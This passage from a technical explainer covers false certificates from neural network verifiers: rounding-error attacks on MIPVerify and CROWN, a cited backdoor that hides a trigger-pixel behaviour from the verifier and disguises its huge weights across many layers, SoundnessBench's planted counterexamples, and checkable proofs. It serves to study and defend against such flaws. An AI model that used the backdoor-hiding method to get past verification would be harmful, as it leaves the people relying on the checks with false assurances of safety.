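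In 82 of the 320 cases, 16 on MNIST and 66 on CIFAR-10, the attack found a misclassified input that MIPVerify had ruled out. It succeeded most often, in 32 of 64 cases, against a fast convolution method with larger rounding errors. In 18 cases the random changes were unnecessary, because the network already misclassified the input from the second step.

Jia and Rinard deliberately moved each image to the edge of what MIPVerify could certify, so these results don't show that certificates for ordinary images are often false. A looser verifier such as CROWN leaves some room for rounding errors. It certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the darkened ones.

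Jia and Rinard argue that neither requiring a margin slightly above zero nor verifying a slightly larger ε than necessary is guaranteed to fix the problem, particularly if an attacker can design the network. To demonstrate this, they built a network with two scores. One is fixed at 10⁻⁷, and the other comes from a neuron that is always off in exact arithmetic. CROWN certified the network, but rounding errors could switch the neuron on and change the classification in all five implementations. The attacker can also multiply both scores by 10⁷ so that the margin no longer looks suspiciously small.

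### A backdoor that the verifier misses

*Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack in which a single rounding error switches a network between two entirely different behaviours. When the input contains a trigger, one neuron's sum is ω − ω + 1, where ω is a huge weight such as 10¹⁷. The network adds the 1 last, gets 1 and switches to the hidden behaviour. The solver inside MIPVerify processes the terms differently and loses the 1, so the neuron seems to be off for every input.

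The first test used a tiny network with 8,500 combinations of weights. Counterexamples existed for every combination, but MIPVerify found none with any of three solvers.

They then added the mechanism to an MNIST classifier that Wong and Kolter had trained to be robust. The trigger is a brightness above 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 1, in the top left pixel, which is black in every MNIST image. When triggered, the network raises its answer by one, so a 3 becomes a 4. Each pixel could change by up to 0.1, which is enough to set off the trigger in any image, so the true error under attack was 100%. MIPVerify reported 4.38%, the same as for the original classifier.

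A weight of 10¹⁷ is easy to spot, but an attacker can spread it over many layers. With 50 layers, the weights need to average only about 2 to produce a large enough ω. At the smallest ω tested, between 92% and 99% of these disguised networks fooled MIPVerify with all three solvers, and at larger values all of them did.

Zombori and colleagues also found that changing every weight at random by up to one part in a billion defends against this attack. The two large terms then no longer cancel, and the remainder is far larger than 1 in magnitude. If the remainder is negative, the backdoor stops working, and if it is positive, the backdoor still works but no longer depends on a rounding error. MIPVerify then found the backdoor for 98.3% of the test images, and the changes did not affect the classifier's accuracy on unmodified images. Zombori and colleagues expect that other attacks are possible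 despite this defence.

Careful rounding inside the verifier only partly solves the problem. A verifier can round every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so that the exact result always lies between them. Kaulen and colleagues report that PyRAT's developers describe their tool as sound under floating-point arithmetic. But a deployed network runs on a machine that also rounds, so its result may fall outside bounds on the exact result. For the neuron above, a verifier that cancels the two large terms first correctly gets 1, while a machine that adds the 1 to ω first gets 0. An attacker can therefore design a network that behaves as certified on one machine and differently on another.

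A bound covers the deployed network only if it holds for every order of operations the hardware might use. When a processor adds numbers in parallel, the number of possible orders can grow exponentially with the number of terms. Another solution is to restrict the values that activations and weights can take. If they are all multiples of 1/16, for example, every exact sum of their products is a multiple of 1/256. As long as the machine's total error in each sum is below 1/512, rounding to the nearest multiple of 1/256 recovers the exact value. Jia and Rinard propose networks of this kind, but note that researchers have studied their training and verification much less than those of other networks.

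### Testing verifiers with planted counterexamples

An ordinary programming error can also make a verifier give a false certificate. Such errors are hard to notice on difficult problems, because if one tool certifies a property and no other tool finds a counterexample, nobody knows whether the certificate is correct.

*SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) tests verifiers on networks trained to have counterexamples chosen in advance. The networks learn to misclassify these inputs by a small margin and to classify the inputs around them correctly. Many verifiers run a quick attack before they attempt a proof, so the counterexamples must be hard to find. The benchmark keeps only those that much stronger attacks failed to find, including one with 1,000 starting points and 5,000 steps from each. This left 206 hidden counterexamples in 26 small networks. The benchmark also includes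 instances without planted counterexamples, so that developers cannot assume that every certificate is wrong.

In the tests, three verifiers issued false certificates. On a network with nine hidden counterexamples, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each wrongly certified all nine instances when they split neurons. When they split the inputs, they wrongly certified six and three, respectively. The network contains an average pooling layer, which replaces each small window of an image with its mean. Both tools use the auto_LiRPA library, which treated every window as moving by its own width. When a window moved by a different distance, the library computed wrong bounds without warning. Comparing the two tools would not have revealed the error, because they share the code that caused it. The library's developers have since fixed it.

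The 2023 version of Marabou falsely certified all ten instances on a network with tanh activations and 19 of 20 on two vision transformers. Its developers suspect a problem in how it used Gurobi's quadratic solver, but the cause remains unknown. Neither the 2024 version nor PyRAT gave any false certificates, though the 2024 version does not support vision transformers.

Passing the benchmark is limited evidence that a verifier is correct, because the benchmark covers only small networks and a few types of layer. Another benchmark in the verification competition tests both kinds of answer by encoding 100 logic formulas as networks, half of which have a counterexample, so the organisers know every correct answer in advance.

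Numerical tolerances can also make it unclear which answer is correct. Suppose that a network's smallest margin is 0.00005. A verifier would be right to certify the network, but an earlier competition could also have accepted an input with this margin as a counterexample, because the input violates the requirement to within the tolerance. Ladner and colleagues changed this rule for 2026. The organisers now run each submitted input through a fixed version of standard software. A counterexample that is valid only within a tolerance of 10⁻⁴ in the outputs still earns points, but it no longer counts as evidence against another tool's certificate.

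The 2026 results list one incorrect answer for α,β-CROWN, 94 for NeuralSAT and 58 for nnenum. These counts include cases in which a tool reported a counterexample but did not supply one, so they are not counts of false certificates.

### Repairing an approximate dual solution

By weak duality, any feasible dual point gives a valid bound. A solver's tolerance means that its dual point may be only nearly feasible, and the reported bound can then be too high. In the two-neuron example, the penalised margin is

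2.5 − h1 − h2 + λ(h1 + h2 − x1 − 2).

At λ = 1, h1 and h2 cancel and the bound is −0.5, the relaxed minimum. If the solver stops at λ = 0.999999 and treats the remaining coefficients of h1 and h2, −0.000001 each, as zero, it reports −0.499997, slightly above the relaxed minimum. Keeping these coefficients and using the known ranges of h1 and h2 repairs the bound. Each output is at most 2, so the two terms together lower the margin by at most 0.000004, and the repaired bound of −0.500001 is valid.

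An SDP needs a similar correction for its matrix. Write ⟨C, X⟩ for the sum of the products of matching entries of two matrices. The SDP minimises ⟨C, X⟩ over positive semidefinite matrices X that satisfy ⟨Ai, X⟩ = bi for each constraint i. For any multipliers yi, the dual slack matrix is S = C − Σ yi Ai, the same matrix as in the low-rank certificates, and every feasible X satisfies

⟨C, X⟩ = Σ yi bi + ⟨S, X⟩.

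The sum Σ yi bi is a valid bound when S is positive semidefinite, but in practice the solver often returns multipliers for which the smallest eigenvalue μ of S is slightly negative. Since X is positive semidefinite, ⟨S, X⟩ is at least μ times the trace of X, which is the sum of its diagonal entries. If the trace is at most R, then

⟨C, X⟩ ≥ Σ yi bi + R·min(μ, 0).

Suppose the solver reports a bound of 0.02 on a safety margin, with μ = −0.000001. If R is 10,000, the repaired bound is 0.02 − 0.01 = 0.01, which still certifies the system. If R is 100,000, the repaired bound is 0.02 − 0.1 = −0.08, and the check is inconclusive. A more accurate solution with μ = −0.0000001 would raise the second bound to 0.01.

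A smaller R also helps. In the SDP for a network, the trace is 1 plus the sum of the entries for the squared inputs and outputs of the neurons. A thousand neurons with outputs of up to 10 contribute up to 100,000. If bound tightening shows that no output exceeds 3.16, they contribute at most about 10,000. The tighter ranges can turn an inconclusive result into a certificate without rerunning the SDP solver.

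Oustry and colleagues applied this kind of repair to AC-OPF in 2022. It suits power grids because the trace of W is the sum of the squared voltage magnitudes, which all have upper limits. If no voltage exceeds 1.1, R is 1,210 for a grid with 1,000 buses. With costs in dollars per hour, an eigenvalue of −0.01 lowers the bound by $12.10 per hour. Generator outputs also have known limits, which can be used to correct their terms as in the two-neuron example. The bounds from the AC study that loosened its solver's tolerances would need a similar correction to count as proofs.

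The computer also rounds when it calculates μ and the final sum. A rigorous program therefore uses a value provably no higher than μ and rounds the result down. The bound is then valid for the network evaluated in exact arithmetic, but it does not account for rounding in the deployed network.

### Proofs that another program can check

Some verifiers write down a proof that a separate program can check. Isac, Barrett, Zhang and Katz described such a verifier in 2022. For branch and bound, a proof can consist of a list of cases with a set of multipliers for each. These are enough for the two-neuron example:

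| Case | Inequalities and their multipliers | Lower bound on the margin |
|---|---|---|
| z1 negative | h2 ≤ (x1 − x2 + 2)/2, times 1; x1 ≤ 1 and −x2 ≤ 1, times ½ each | 0.5 |
| z1 non-negative, z2 negative | x1 ≤ 1 and x2 ≤ 1, times 1 each | 0.5 |
| z1 non-negative, z2 non-negative | x1 ≤ 1, times 2 | 0.5 |

The checker multiplies the inequalities in each row by their multipliers, adds them, and confirms that the cases cover all inputs. It can use fractions to avoid rounding. It does not have to find the multipliers or decide which neurons to split, so it can be much simpler than the verifier. An error in the search may produce a proof that fails the check, but not a false certificate.

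A checkable proof would make it less important how carefully someone wrote the verifier. Vibecheck came second in the 2026 competition. Its developers call it "vibe-coded", which usually means an AI model wrote the code from plain-language instructions. It doesn't appear in the list of incorrect results, but a checkable proof would be stronger evidence for each certificate.

The overhead depends on the number of cases. The drone controller in an earlier section took 2.6 billion cases with relaxed clipping. Storing 100 multipliers of 8 bytes for each case would take about 2 terabytes, and the checker would have to process all of them. Exact fractions also take longer to add than floating-point numbers. Solving the MILP itself in exact arithmetic would also avoid rounding errors, but Jia and Rinard doubt it would be fast enough.

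Zhou, Shen and colleagues point out that each proof-producing method also works only with a particular verifier, so it cannot test most other tools. The competition does not yet require proofs. Its organisers can check a counterexample by running it, but they have no such check for a certificate. Ladner and colleagues name mandatory proofs as a longer-term goal.

A checker starts from the inequalities the verifier gives it. If the verifier misread the network file, as auto_LiRPA in effect did with the pooling layer, the proof can be correct but apply to a different network. To catch this, the checker has to derive the inequalities directly from the file. Even then, the proof usually applies to the network in exact arithmetic.

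### What no bound covers

A certificate applies only to the stated set of inputs. Moving a handwritten 8 sideways by one pixel can turn black pixels white, so a certificate for changes of up to 0.1 per pixel does not cover the moved image. A network certified for demands between 60% and 100% of the maximum has no guarantee at 55%. An operator can check the demand before each use and run an ordinary solver instead when it is outside the range.

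The set of states that a bound covers can also depend on the network's predictions. Chevalier and Chatzivasileiadis bound the error of a neural network that models power flow, but only at states that the network predicts to be within the limits. This makes sense if an optimiser uses the network, because the optimiser rejects all other states. But an operator who used the same network to monitor the grid could encounter a safe state that the network wrongly predicts to be outside the limits, and the bound would not cover the error there.

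The grid model may also be wrong. In the two-bus solar example, the line has a resistance of 0.16, and the squared voltage is at most 1 + 0.32·p for a solar output p. At p = 0.65 this gives 1.208, just below the limit of 1.21. If the line's real resistance is 0.20, the squared voltage is about 1.24 and exceeds the limit, although the proof contains no mistake. The engineer could let the resistance range from 0.16 to 0.20 and certify the worst case. The bound becomes 1 + 0.40·p, which allows a solar output of at most 0.525. This protects against an error in the resistance, but not against a line that is missing from the model.

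Finally, the margin may not capture the harm that matters. The transient stability index measures only the angles between rotors, so it can be positive while voltages are too low. A limit on total load shedding treats a megawatt cut from a hospital the same as a megawatt cut from a warehouse. If the operator cares about the difference, the margin has to give the hospital a higher weight or a separate limit.
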